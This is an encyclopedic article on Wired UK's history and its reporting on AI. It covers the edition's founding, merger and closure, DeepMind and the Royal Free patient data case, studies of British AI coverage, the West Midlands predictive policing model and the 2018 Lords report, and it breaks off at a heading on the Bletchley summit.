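# Wired UK and its reporting on artificial intelligence

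## How the British edition was founded, merged and closed

Wired UK was the British edition of *Wired*, an American magazine about technology and its effects on business, politics and culture. Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and *GQ*, produced it in London from 2009 until its last print issue in winter 2025. An earlier British edition, under other owners, ran from 1995 to 1997. Much of the growth of AI in Britain took place while the later edition was in print. DeepMind, the country's best-known AI company, started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and it is now called Google DeepMind. The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Wired's London journalists worked for a British publication with its own editor and website in DeepMind's early years, but were part of a single global newsroom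 by the time the Institute was set up.

### The first attempt, 1995 to 1997

Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe led the group that founded *Wired* in 1993. Their company, Wired Ventures, owned the magazine until 1998, when investors took control and sold it to Condé Nast, according to Nieman Lab, a site about the news business. The Independent's *Meaty mag* gave the British edition's launch date as 24 March 1995 and described it as the third version, after the American and Japanese ones. Wired Ventures and the Guardian's parent group held equal stakes in the British edition, and the Guardian side in effect ran it.

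The partnership lasted three issues. Arthur wrote in *Crossed wires at 'Wired'* that sales had reportedly fallen from 60,000 to 25,000 despite a billboard and television campaign, and the American head office then sued to make the Guardian group stop publishing. Arthur's explanation was partly that the British edition lacked glamour. Some 4,000 copies of the American magazine had been reaching British shops each month, and readers liked them because they came from abroad, while the British edition had British adverts and familiar bylines. Alun Anderson, then editor of *New Scientist*, called the British edition "a hopeless mess" and thought it needed more British cynicism about technology.

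Wired Ventures relaunched the magazine alone, with an almost entirely new staff. Gyford (2003), who had joined the second version, listed everyone he could remember from both in *Wired UK employees*, and only four names appear on both lists. The new team did better. By early 1997 it was selling 40,000 copies a month, but Arthur (1997), in *Magazine of the US digerati fails to hack it here*, put the survival level for most monthlies at 50,000 and guessed that Wired UK, with its expensive paper and elaborate design, needed to sell about twice as many copies as it did to break even. The parent company could not cover the loss. It had hoped to raise $100 million on the American stock market, then $55 million, and in the end sold a stake privately for $21.5 million. The British edition closed with its March 1997 issue, and 32 people lost their jobs. Anderson had changed his mind by then, and told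 Arthur that another year would probably have saved it.

### Condé Nast's edition and its editors

Condé Nast announced a second attempt at a British edition in June 2008. Nicholas Coleridge, its managing director in Britain, said research showed the time was right and promised advertisers "an unduplicated readership of key opinion formers" (Gallagher, 2008, *Condé Nast launching Wired in the UK*). Advertising buyers were less sure, and one told Marketing Week, in *Will Wired UK magazine be another flash in the pan?*, that he would rather launch something online. He did see a gap on the shelf between *PC World*, *GQ* and the gadget magazine *Stuff*, and a potential readership of well-off men over 30. The new publisher, Jamie Jouning, said the edition would share some content with the American one but be a little more irreverent.

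David Rowan, who had edited *The Jewish Chronicle* and before that the Guardian's websites, became the first editor. His launch issue, dated May 2009, ran to 186 pages and listed a dozen editorial staff and nine contributing editors. In it, 46 futurists described life in 2049. Rowan's opening letter called the team "unreconstructed optimists". Ponsford (2009), in *Press Gazette's verdict on Wired Magazine*, found this slightly excessive in the middle of a recession, but thought the issue impressive and good value at £3.90. *We read WiReD, so you don't have to* (2009), from the technology news site The Register, was harsher, calling the magazine "tentative, defensive and nervous" and complaining that its senior editors seemed uninterested in science. Both reviews covered only one issue, so they are weak evidence about the magazine's later reporting on AI. Rowan's letter is better evidence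 because in it the editor himself describes the attitude he wanted the magazine to have.

Rowan stayed until early 2017, when he left to build a business and work with startups. Greg Williams, his deputy since January 2010, took over that February. The magazine had a circulation of 54,000 at the time, according to Beeson (2017) in *Wired UK magazine appoints Greg Williams as new editor*. At the end of 2017, it went from ten issues a year to six.

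### Advertising, conferences and consulting

In 2020 Press Gazette, the British journalism trade paper, listed Wired UK's sources of income in order of importance: advertising, events, magazine sales, consulting, affiliate income (commission on products readers buy through links) and books. Magazine sales had never been the main source. Conferences had become important enough that staff quickly built online replacements when the pandemic stopped Wired Health in London and Wired Pulse in Vienna.

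Wired's consulting business began in Britain, where Condé Nast launched Wired Consulting in February 2012. Rowan explained that his editors learned more from the designers, entrepreneurs and technologists they interviewed than they could fit into the magazine, so they would use the rest "to help businesses plan ahead" (Roush, 2012, *Wired journalists in UK now doing consulting*). After a relaunch in September 2014, the consultancy sold two main products, corporate away-days and a retainer service, in which Wired staff and contributors gave talks and led brainstorming sessions on coming threats and opportunities (Digiday, *Why Wired UK is in the consulting business*). It later added white papers and workshops on trends. According to a job advertisement for Wired Consulting, its consultants were in direct contact with the editorial and events teams.

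Wired UK's editors were close to its commercial side. Williams ran the Wired Money and Wired Security conferences before he became editor, according to InPublishing's *Greg Williams Named as Editor of Wired*. During his editorship, Condé Nast merged the advertising sales of Wired UK and Ars Technica UK, a technology news site it owned. The two editorial teams stayed independent of each other, but the American editor of Ars Technica welcomed the deal because it would allow editorial programmes that "align perfectly with the cutting edge businesses of our clients", according to FIPP's *Condé Nast Britain's Wired and Ars Technica combine their marketing power*.

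That is an odd thing for an editor to say, and readers can fairly keep it in mind when they read the magazine's coverage of technology companies. It isn't evidence that any client shaped an article. A more general pressure was more likely, because a business that sells firms help preparing for technological change does better when its customers expect the change to be large.

### The merger

In December 2020 Condé Nast announced that it would unify the editorial structures of five titles across countries, including *Vogue*, *GQ* and *Wired*. The following March Gideon Lichfield joined from *MIT Technology Review* as Wired's global editorial director, to set strategy, vision and tone for the American, British, Italian and Japanese editions, according to FIPP's *Condé Nast appoints Gideon Lichfield Global Editorial Director of Wired*. In May 2021 he made Williams, the British editor, his deputy.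 Williams kept the British print edition, the events and the supplements, but FIPP's *Wired appoints Greg Williams Deputy Global Editorial Director* described his new work mostly as business development outside the US, in consulting and consumer events.

In January 2022 Lichfield announced that Wired was merging its US and UK editions, "previously two entirely separate publications", into one site at wired.com. He added that the two newsrooms "are already working as one", in a passage quoted by the British magazine publishers' association, PPA (2022). The print magazines would stay separate but share many stories. MediaPost's *'Wired' Merges U.S., U.K. Editions, Enhances Coverage Of International Tech Challenges* noted that Lichfield had left this news until almost the end of an essay about technology that ran to nearly 1,600 words.

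The essay marked a change in the magazine's stated attitude from Rowan's unreconstructed optimism of 2009, at least for the global title to which London now belonged. Lichfield asked what *Wired*, "a publication born to celebrate technology", should be when many people blamed technology for so much. He answered that optimists and pessimists both miss the point, since it is people who bring about change, and that the magazine should take an even-handed look at problems such as climate change, health care and the future of democracy.

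By 2023, wired.co.uk apparently redirected to wired.com. That August, Katie Drummond, who had run global news and entertainment at Vice, took over Lichfield's post. An unsigned letter sent with the January/February 2025 issue told subscribers that the print magazine had "gone global" and would appear four times a year instead of six. Maher (2024), in *Wired UK to go quarterly and merge teams with global editions*, understood that no staff changes would follow. A British title still formally existed, since Condé Nast's *IPSO Annual Statement 2024* (2025) listed Wired among the eleven publications that the company placed under IPSO, the main British press regulator.

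Two people left the London office during 2025 and Wired did not replace them. Seven more left at the end of the year, including Williams, the managing editor, the global design director and the editors for science, features and business. Tobitt (2026), in *Wired pulls plug on UK print edition*, calculated that the team had roughly halved in under twelve months. The winter 2025 issue was the last.

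Williams became executive editor of Exponential View, a research and publishing company that also advises AI laboratories, according to Roush (2026), in *Williams departs Wired for Exponential View*. Azeem Azhar, whom Gyford lists among the 1995 staff, founded the company. Later in 2026 Williams moved to the Economist Group's business-to-business arm.

### Why print stopped in Britain and not in America

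Wired UK's six issues of 2024 had an average circulation of 32,404, about 40 per cent below the 2017 figure. That average overstates how many people bought the magazine, because it includes 10,302 copies that Condé Nast gave away and 7,399 digital copies for users of services like Apple News+, who pay one fee to read many magazines. Only 10,080 copies went to individual subscribers, and another 4,838 were sold singly in shops.

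In her explanation to Tobitt, Drummond said the US has a subscriber base "who still pay to get Wired in the mail", and "that's not how the Wired UK business was built". The audited figures support her explanation. In the second half of 2025 the American auditor counted 482,935 subscriptions, of which 280,384 were digital only. The other roughly 200,000 included the printed magazine, about twenty times the number of individual subscribers in Britain. The British figure comes from a different auditor and a different year, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

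The closure fits better with Wired's own plans, which rest on digital subscriptions sold worldwide, than with a general retreat from print at Condé Nast's British company. Print still brought in 45 per cent of the British company's revenue in 2025, according to Tobitt (2025) in *Conde Nast UK's plan for digital revenue to match print*. In April 2026 Condé Nast's chief executive told staff that the company would end Wired's Italian edition as well, according to TheWrap's *Condé Nast Shutters Self Magazine, Folds Wellness Coverage Into Allure and Glamour*.

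### What remains in London

Drummond disputes that London has lost out. The people who run newsletters, social media and video for all of Wired are now based there, because their working day starts before New York's. She told Tobitt that she wanted the London office to cover Britain and the EU better "rather than to feel like an appendage of a US operation", and that she expected its headcount to return to its earlier level.

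Some of that has happened. In April 2026 Wired hired Rosie Swash for the new post of deputy editor in London. She had spent 17 years at the Guardian, where she led technology, science, environment and health coverage as senior news editor. In a staff memo reprinted in Roush (2026), *Wired hires Swash as deputy editor in London*, Wired's executive editor, Brian Barrett, assigned her to handle breaking news in the British time zone and increase investment in coverage of the region. Isabella Ward, a Bloomberg equities reporter with a master's degree in physics, followed in June as a London staff writer, according to Roush (2026), *Wired hires Bloomberg's Ward as a staff writer*. The two hires known by name are still far fewer than the nine departures, and Swash reports to Barrett, whereas Williams edited his own magazine. Drummond's promise concerns the number of people in the office, and she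 has not proposed bringing back a British edition.

Tobitt (2026) reported in *Wired launching forum-style app as added subscriber benefit* that Wired as a whole had more than 500,000 paying subscribers by June 2026. Visits to wired.com, however, fell to 14.5 million in February 2026, the lowest monthly figure in three years. When the company launched a global app in September, Drummond said she was "very comfortable" with a smaller audience if it was loyal, according to an Axios report cited by Roush (2026) in *Wired launches a new global app*.

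### Whose article is it?

Because of this history, only some of the AI coverage by Wired's London staff can fairly be called Wired UK's reporting. A 2015 article about DeepMind on wired.co.uk can, because it was the work of a separate British edition whose own editor was responsible for it. So can the Wired UK articles sampled in a 2018 study of British AI coverage. By late 2023, when the government presented the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit, the London staff shared a site with their American colleagues and worked under a global editorial director. An article from that time about the institute or the summit can accurately be credited to "Wired's London newsroom", but only if its writer worked in London.

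Articles from 2021 and 2022 are harder to assign to one edition. Lichfield was already in charge of strategy, and by January 2022 he was describing one team, but the British website still existed. For those years, an article's byline is a safer guide to its edition than its date.

A web address no longer shows which edition commissioned an old piece, because wired.co.uk now leads to wired.com. Publication in the British magazine isn't decisive either, because it carried some American material from the start and much more after 2022. Even a London byline is limited evidence of British editorial control in the merged newsroom. Wired's *Senior Writer, Science Frontiers*, an advertisement for a reporting job in London, had the writer reporting to the director of a global desk for science, politics and security, so an editor in another country may have shaped the angle of a story reported in Britain.

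## How it covered DeepMind and the AI industry

In July 2015 Wired UK ran a feature titled *DeepMind: inside Google's super-brain*. Company profiles often have "inside" in the title because they show readers a place they can't visit themselves. Reporters need permission to visit too, so they usually start by asking the company's press office. If the company agrees, it decides who will talk, for how long and about which projects, and it may ask the magazine to hold the article until a product or scientific paper is out. This access gives the reporter scenes, quotations and technical explanations that no outsider could supply. The company has chosen much of this material, though it normally has no say over the wording.

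A company can choose which reporters get access next time. This matters more to a technology magazine, which needs the same few firms year after year, than to a general newspaper, whose reporters may write about a company once and never need it again. Wired UK's conferences and consulting business gave it another reason to stay on good terms with these firms. This dependence is more likely to lead reporters to skip some awkward questions and give more room to what the founders hope to achieve than to make them write something they don't believe.

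Two later articles in other publications portray DeepMind very differently. Whipple (2018), *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, is a Times Magazine profile of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. It opens with Hassabis arriving at his office beside King's Cross, and a joke about how modestly his working day begins. The introduction describes his mission as using AI "to solve everything in our lives". DeepMind was presumably pleased with the profile, since it kept a copy in its own media storage.

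Hassabis refused several requests to be interviewed for *DeepMind and Google*, a long article about the struggle for control of the company. Its scene from his early career is less flattering. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to speak at a conference called the Singularity Summit, and his lecture there was an "alibi", since he really needed one minute with the investor Peter Thiel. A founder might tell that story himself, but a press office would probably leave out that the lecture was an alibi. Articles written without access have their own weakness, because people who talk about a company without its approval have motives too.

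The title of Wired UK's feature suggests Whipple's kind of access, but a title is weak evidence of how an article treats its subject. The month the feature was published, doctors from a London hospital group approached DeepMind about a project that later brought the company its first serious public criticism.

### The Royal Free patient records

The hospital group was the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust. According to *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017), Google and the Trust signed an agreement on 29 September 2015, and patients' records began to flow to servers used by DeepMind on 18 November. DeepMind announced the project on 24 February 2016. It described a phone app called Streams, which would alert clinicians to acute kidney injury, but did not mention how much data it had received. The Guardian that day reported the company's assurances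 that the data would never be linked to Google accounts and that the app involved no AI "for the moment".

New Scientist broke the real story on 29 April 2016, in an article by Hal Hodson, who later co-wrote the paper with Julia Powles. Hodson had obtained the agreement, which was by then seven months old. It covered every admission, discharge and transfer at the Trust's hospitals over more than five years, including those of people who had never had a kidney test. It also allowed Google to build tools for "detection, diagnosis and decision support" across a range of illnesses, and it didn't restrict the use of AI on the data. Hodson has an obvious interest in showing that his reporting mattered, but there had been no public discussion of the scale of the transfer before his article.

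In a second document, a memorandum from January 2016, the Trust listed "reputational gain from a strategic alliance with an unrivalled partner" among its reasons for the partnership. DeepMind's prestige was part of what the hospital wanted. How magazines write about AI companies matters partly because admiring coverage is one way a young company acquires prestige.

On 3 July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act (*Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust*, 2017). The Trust had shared the records of 1.6 million patients without their knowledge or consent and without a chance to opt out, according to the ICO's *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit*. In 2023, a judge struck out a claim brought on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision,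 as Mourby (2025) explains in *Private by default*.

Wired appears in this story mainly as a place where DeepMind answered its critics. It interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who ran DeepMind's health work, around the time of a new five-year agreement with the Trust in November 2016. ITPro's *DeepMind's co-founder says access to NHS data is essential* describes the interview. Suleyman said that DeepMind "absolutely had good reason" to have the data, that critics were trying to damage its reputation, and that its arrangements were "entirely standard and entirely conventional". In response to the complaint that DeepMind hadn't gone to the medical devices regulator before trying out the app, he said it had needed no approval while it was only testing.

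Suleyman told Wired that DeepMind was only a "processor", which in data protection law means a firm that handles data on someone else's instructions. The "controller" decides what the data are for and carries most of the legal responsibility. Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind was arguably a joint controller. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, DeepMind's response to the ruling, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the ICO had agreed with the company on this point. But they acknowledged that the ICO had found no satisfactory legal basis for using patients' data to test the app. DeepMind had also treated the app as technology for clinicians and had not made it accountable to patients and the public. "We got that wrong," Suleyman and King wrote.

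An interview like this is useful even when the answers are self-serving, because it puts them on the record for others to check, but it is a poor way to find out what is in a contract. New Scientist could contradict the company's description of the project because it had a document the company hadn't published. ITPro says the magazine got it through a freedom of information request. Such requests matter more in Wired UK's reporting on government.

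Wired, the BBC, The Verge and others covered Powles and Hodson's paper when it came out in March 2017, according to LML's *Dr. Powles publishes 'Google DeepMind and Healthcare in an Age of Algorithms'*, a notice from Powles's research group at Cambridge. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, complained that Wired's article was "written with access to Google DeepMind executives" and reused a nine-month-old quotation from the group as though nothing had changed since. The article also quoted DeepMind's charge that the paper contained "a series of significant factual and analytical errors", and medConfidential challenged the company to publish its evidence.

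medConfidential was a party to the dispute, and asking a company to respond to criticism is ordinary good practice. The old quotation is a minor matter. The remark about errors is a fairer target, because a reader can't judge an accusation of that kind unless the company says what the errors are, and a reporter with executives on the phone is well placed to ask.

Neither ITPro nor medConfidential says which edition of Wired it means. The British one is more likely, since the story was about a London company and a London hospital and the two editions still had separate newsrooms. Neither edition seems to have driven the story in its first year. Powles and Hodson cite four articles each from the Guardian, the BBC and the technology site TechCrunch, three from New Scientist and none from Wired. Their reference list isn't a survey of the press, and their account stops in late 2016, but they were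 looking for every document they could find and would probably have cited a Wired article if there had been one. TechCrunch, which also covers technology companies, reported on the January memorandum and on the regulators' questions about Streams.

### What the Reuters Institute counted

The best evidence of how Wired UK usually reported on AI, rather than how it dealt with one company, is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study by Brennen and Nielsen that the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford published in December 2018. They examined 760 articles about AI from six British outlets, including Wired UK, over eight months of 2018. They counted the news pegs, meaning the events that prompted the articles, and the sources that journalists used, and combined these counts with a closer reading of the articles.

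The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) found that nearly 60 per cent of the news articles had a peg from industry, such as a new product, an announcement or a company initiative. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. The outlets also regularly covered promotional events, start-ups, investments and buyouts. Industry accounted for 33 per cent of the unique sources in the sample, almost twice the share from academia and six times the share from government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Elon Musk appeared in nearly 12 per cent of the articles.

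Most of these figures pool all six outlets, so they don't describe Wired UK specifically. But industry was the most-cited kind of source at every outlet except the Guardian, so Wired UK must also have cited companies more than academics, officials or campaigners. The pooled figures don't show how much more. A technology magazine might be expected to report more product launches than a newspaper, but it also publishes more long features, which often aren't tied to a news event.

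J. Scott Brennen, the lead author, discussed the results in the context of cuts to specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. That explanation makes sense for a newspaper, where a general reporter with an hour to spare may have little besides a press release to go on. It fits Wired UK less well, because its whole staff specialised in technology. If Wired UK also favoured industry sources, lack of expertise is unlikely to be the main reason. Specialists know more executives than general reporters do, and their readers want to hear from executives.

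An article with an industry peg can still be critical, as when it reports that a product has failed or reviews one sceptically. Brennen and Nielsen's closer reading of the coverage is therefore stronger criticism than their percentages. They found that coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about the value of AI, presented it as a competent answer to public problems, and gave little space to arguments about its effects. They also found a political divide, with right-leaning outlets stressing economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones stressing ethics and discrimination. These judgements concern British coverage as a whole and may apply more to some of the six outlets than others.

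The sample also comes entirely from Greg Williams's second year as editor, so it can't be used to judge the 2015 profile, which appeared when David Rowan was editor, or anything London staff wrote after the merger.

### The all-purpose technology

The same team developed the argument in *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a study of the language British news outlets used about the future of AI. Artificial general intelligence usually means a single system that can do whatever a human mind can. According to the study, journalists' choice of sources and comparisons created an expectation of something that only resembled this, a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", which it defines as "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem".

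In the 2018 sample, reporters described AI products as solutions for cancer, renewable energy and coffee delivery. The products might have had little in common technically, but all were called AI. Even if no single article was wrong, a regular reader could easily conclude that one technology was behind them all and would soon be able to do everything else. General-purpose models have since taken on many tasks that needed separate products in 2018, so that expectation now looks less fanciful. The criticism of how journalists arrived at it still stands, because they relied heavily on people who were selling the products.

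Many computer scientists have the opposite complaint, that the press is obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that most of the research points the other way. Canadian researchers found few critical voices in their country's established media, which treated AI more as business news than as science. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". An exception is early work on British headlines about generative AI, which found that they alternated between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. But most of the research Nielsen drew on predates the surge in coverage of generative AI.

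More recent evidence on Britain is limited to health data. Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) draws on 1,329 articles from national, healthcare, technology and campaigning outlets, along with social media, from March 2025 to June 2026. AI is now central to the debate about health data. The goodwill of the pandemic years has largely gone, and journalists ask more often who benefits when a company gets access to patients' data. Stories also tend to start in campaigning outlets before reaching the national press. A specialist magazine's reporting on the Royal Free affair raised the same question about who benefits ten years earlier. The findings can't be generalised to all AI reporting, because British journalists have had a decade of practice at being suspicious about health data.

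Reporters who cover AI still recognise the habits that Brennen and Nielsen described. At a Reuters Institute conference in 2026, Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism said that journalists sometimes write about AI as if it were magic, which suits the companies that make it. According to *AI*, Geere's account of the event, McIntyre's remedy is to talk to a technology company's lowest-paid workers, such as the people who label its data. They may be more willing to speak than their better-paid colleagues, and reporters can meet them without going through a press office. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center complained that news outlets run many stories about what companies say will happen but don't often check whether it did. The Royal Free's prediction in November 2016 that Streams would help to save around 10,000 lives a year would have been a good one to check.

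## How it reported on algorithms in policing and government

Public bodies are easier to check than technology companies because they have to keep records and publish many of them. In the West Midlands, the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the local force, publishes online the papers that police submit to an ethics committee, along with the committee's minutes and advice. In August 2020, when Wired UK was still a separate edition, it used these papers for a story headlined *Police built an AI to predict violent crime. It was seriously flawed*. Anyone can compare the parts of the story quoted in a newsletter with the papers.

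### The Most Serious Violence model

The model in the story, Most Serious Violence, was part of the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS). West Midlands Police led the programme, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, funded it. Seven other police forces and the National Crime Agency were founding partners. The consulting firm Accenture worked on the programme, and its staff helped answer the committee's questions. *Force given another £5 million to test predictive policing technology* (Thompson, 2019) reported that the Home Office was still adding money in July 2019.

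The police described the design in the National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019). The model covered people already in police records and estimated how likely each was to face a first charge for serious violence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. Its data came from four forces' crime reports, intelligence reports, custody records and files on organised crime groups. The team turned these into indicators, some of which were simple counts, such as how often a person had committed an offence, been a victim or come up in an intelligence report. Others came from software that scored how closely officers' free text related to guns or knives, or measured how closely a person was linked to people already charged with serious violence.

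The team then trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of many decision trees, on records from before 2014 to find patterns that came before a serious offence. They tested it on records from 2015 and 2016. Everyone in the data would get a risk score, and the police meant to set the cut-off so that each force received a list short enough to act on, perhaps 100 to 150 people. They left out ethnicity, gender and location, but acknowledged that a model trained on biased records will reflect the bias.

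The police wanted such a list because the Home Office had asked for new insights into serious violence, and a committee of MPs had criticised the government for not knowing how many young people were at risk of it. The police said they had no structured way to see who might be heading for a first serious offence, and that officers' judgements could be biased too. They proposed to use the scores to direct support from health, education and youth services, not to investigate anyone. A force that can help only a hundred people has to choose them somehow, and officers also make mistakes, usually without anyone measuring how many.

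### Predicting a rare crime

Superintendent Nick Dale, who presented the model, told the committee in November 2019 that the data covered about 2.4 million people, of whom roughly 1,300, or about 0.05 per cent, committed a first offence of this kind (West Midlands Police Ethics Committee, 2019). Accuracy is a misleading measure of a model that predicts such a rare event.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people out of 100,000 will offend, and that a model flags 1,000 people, including 50 of the 100 future offenders. It has found half of them, but the other 950 people it flagged, or 95 per cent, would never have offended. Its makers could still advertise it as 99 per cent accurate, because it is right about 99,000 of the 100,000 people, nearly all of whom it correctly didn't flag. A model that flagged nobody would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would find no future offenders.

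Precision, the share of flagged people who go on to offend, is a better measure. It is 5 per cent in the invented example. Picking names at random would achieve a precision equal to the share of the whole group who go on to offend, so that share is the baseline for comparison. UK Government research on people on probation uses the same baseline for a model that predicts no better than chance.

NDAS did report precision, at 54 per cent for the West Midlands and 74 per cent for West Yorkshire. Almost all the committee's members thought 54 per cent very low. Dale replied that finding a manageable group of people, more than half of whom would offend, was an unprecedented opportunity to intervene. The arithmetic favoured Dale, because such a list would have been about a thousand times better than chance. But a result that good should have made people doubt it was correct, and the minutes don't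 record anyone raising that doubt.

Even at those rates, the model would have missed most offenders. If it had flagged 100 people for each force, it would have identified 128 of the roughly 1,300 offenders, about a tenth, assuming the total covers both forces.

The committee raised stronger objections than the one based on the percentage. It asked whether the police already knew these people were high risk, in which case the model would add little. It also warned that acting on a wrong prediction could be very harmful, whereas the police had written that "inaccurate forecasts will have minimal impact on individual rights". It voted unanimously to ask for more information before giving advice.

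### The coding error and the committee's vote

In March 2020 the police reported that the team had found a coding error in "the definition of the training dataset" while preparing the model for use. The error made the model "unviable", according to the National Data Analytics Solution's *Proposed Approach to develop an Ethical Framework* (2020). With the data available, the team could not identify people before they committed a first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision". The police did not explain what was wrong with the definition. The mistake presumably affected the test as well, because testing a model on later years normally shows whether it has merely memorised its training data.

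Committee members sent written comments that spring, which appear with the replies in West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020). One member wanted the team to work out why the model had failed before looking for another use for it, and recommended the statistician David Spiegelhalter's advice to drop terms like "accuracy" and "false positive" and describe results as numbers of people. The police offered to try stating how many people a model would identify, how many of those it would identify wrongly and how many it would miss.

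By July the police were calling the model's real precision "significantly lower" than the 54 and 74 per cent they had believed it to be. They had tried dropping the requirements that the offence be a person's first, that it involve a weapon, and that the weapon be a gun or knife. The National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee that precision was highest with all three dropped, but still below the earlier figures. The task had also become much easier, since 1.9 per cent of about 400,000 people now counted as offenders. The model was also much less useful for its original purpose of reaching people before they did anything so serious, because many of those at the top of the new list had already had a lot of contact with the police.

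The police therefore suggested using the model to narrow down lists that forces already made. They tried this on a reconstruction of the selection method used by Project Guardian, the West Midlands scheme against youth violence and knife crime:

| Group | People | Serious violence within two years | Of these, with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Guardian's list | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
| Those on the list whom the model also rated as elevated risk | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |

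The improvement from 37 to 45 per cent could be due to chance in groups of this size, and the police called the results preliminary. Narrowing the list also left out 11 of the 24 people who went on to commit serious violence. A force with room for only 29 people might accept that, but the result is modest for a programme that was supposed to find people the police had overlooked.

On 1 July 2020 the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. Members still couldn't see how the project improved on existing decisions, why its precision was good enough or what would protect young people from unjust or coercive treatment, all concerns they had raised before. One member felt that it was being "pushed forward no matter what". At the same meeting the committee praised the force's data scientists for abandoning a different model, meant to predict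 violence from reports of community tension, because the data couldn't support it.

### What Wired UK added

The committee can only advise the commissioner and the chief constable, and few people outside the West Midlands were likely to have read its papers. Wired UK told a national audience that the police had admitted to "serious flaws that made it unusable". The newsletter's extracts include a warning that inaccurate models could lead to sanctions against people nobody had good reason to suspect. The warning matches a comment in the committee's spring papers word for word, so the magazine had almost certainly used them. The magazine also kept the end of the comment, in which the member credited the team with evaluating its own work and finding the flaws. The police had replied that they would have made every effort to avoid coercive action based on the model alone.

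Wired UK also linked the case to the Black Lives Matter protests and to an open letter in which more than 1,400 mathematicians called for an end to work on predictive policing. The project's own team, not the magazine, found the fault, and the committee had advised rejecting the model a month before the article appeared. The magazine recognised that a local committee's papers contained a national story, which was worthwhile because the Home Office was paying for the project and other forces might adopt the result.

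This kind of reporting is limited because committee papers contain only what the police chose to tell the committee. Freedom of information requests can fill some of the gaps. In its response to one, published as *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, West Midlands Police said it had no equality impact assessments (formal studies of how a programme might affect different groups) for NDAS. The omission is notable because the programme's managers had written at length about racial bias.

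### What happened to the programme

In a later paper, the National Data Analytics Solution described Most Serious Violence as "paused due to the inclusion of predictive analytics" and did not mention the coding error. The same paper introduced a dashboard named Violent Crime, which had no predictive modelling but still sorted individuals into categories. One category was for people whom the police had never suspected of violent crime, but who had been a suspect or offender in another crime and had a direct connection to someone recently involved in violent crime.

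Minutes of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2022) show that in November 2021 the police assured members that the dashboard did not try to predict how likely anyone was to offend. The committee advised approval with minor amendments, but complained that the team hadn't followed up on the committee's suggestion to add automatic flags for vulnerable people. The superintendent responsible for NDAS was still attending in March 2022 (West Midlands Police Ethics Committee, 2022).

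Meanwhile the force's own data laboratory was forecasting violence by place instead of by person. It divided the region into squares of about one kilometre and estimated how much violent crime and knife crime each would have over four weeks. In December 2020 the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2021) advised approving both models with major amendments. Members worried that officers would trust the maps too much and respond with coercive tactics such as more stop and search. The laboratory's presenter expected the violence forecasts to guide prevention work more than tactical policing.

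West Midlands Police (2022) confirmed in answer to a freedom of information request that it was testing both kinds of forecast by August 2022. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, lists a West Midlands knife crime model meant to inform decisions about patrols. If it is the same model, its use has moved towards everyday policing, and the committee had wanted the uses spelled out in advance because of that possibility. In December 2025 West Midlands Police said four machine learning models were in use.

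### The Lords report of 2018

Wired UK also covered national policy on AI well before the government set up its AI Safety Institute. On 16 April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, published the results of a ten-month inquiry. Parliament supplied both the document and a summary, but reporters still had to decide what mattered in it.

Parliament's notice was headlined *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). Wired UK's headline was *Lords warn of 'big five' data grabs and ethical failures in AI* (2018), according to a blog that quoted two sentences of the article. The technology site Verdict wrote that the committee wanted AI regulated "before it gets out of hand".

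The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) supports the magazine's headline better than Verdict's summary. The peers wanted the government and the competition authority to review how large technology companies controlled data, and they wanted audits of the datasets behind AI systems to avoid building in old prejudices. They warned that regulators might have to ban unexplainable systems from sensitive areas of life. But they thought that "AI-specific regulation is not appropriate at this stage" and preferred to leave the work to existing regulators, guided by five ethical principles. They were optimistic overall, thought Britain could be among the world leaders in AI, and recommended a growth fund for smaller companies and more visas for skilled workers. Wired UK's headline was fair to the warnings but gave little idea of that optimism.

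Wired UK pointed out that the peers had named several organisations, including the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the AI Council and the Government Office for AI, without explaining how each would influence strategy. It quoted Michael Veale, a researcher on public-sector machine learning at University College London, who wondered whether the bodies were "spreading too thinly". British coverage of AI that year drew on industry more than on any other kind of source, but here the magazine turned to an academic with relevant expertise on the practical question of who would do what.

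In December 2020 another Lords committee concluded that the government needed to coordinate its AI policy better, according to UK Parliament's *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). This is close to the problem Wired UK had raised more than two years earlier, though it doesn't prove that the bodies Veale had in mind caused the poor coordination.

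The peers considered press coverage of AI important but occasionally "sensationalist", and the UK Government repeated that passage in its response. They also thought many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and expected its real risks to be more mundane than superintelligent machines, a judgement that The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) disputed the next day. Even so, they wanted the government to convene a global summit on how countries should develop and regulate AI. Ministers held one at Bletchley Park five and a half years later.

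## The Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute and the stance on AI risk

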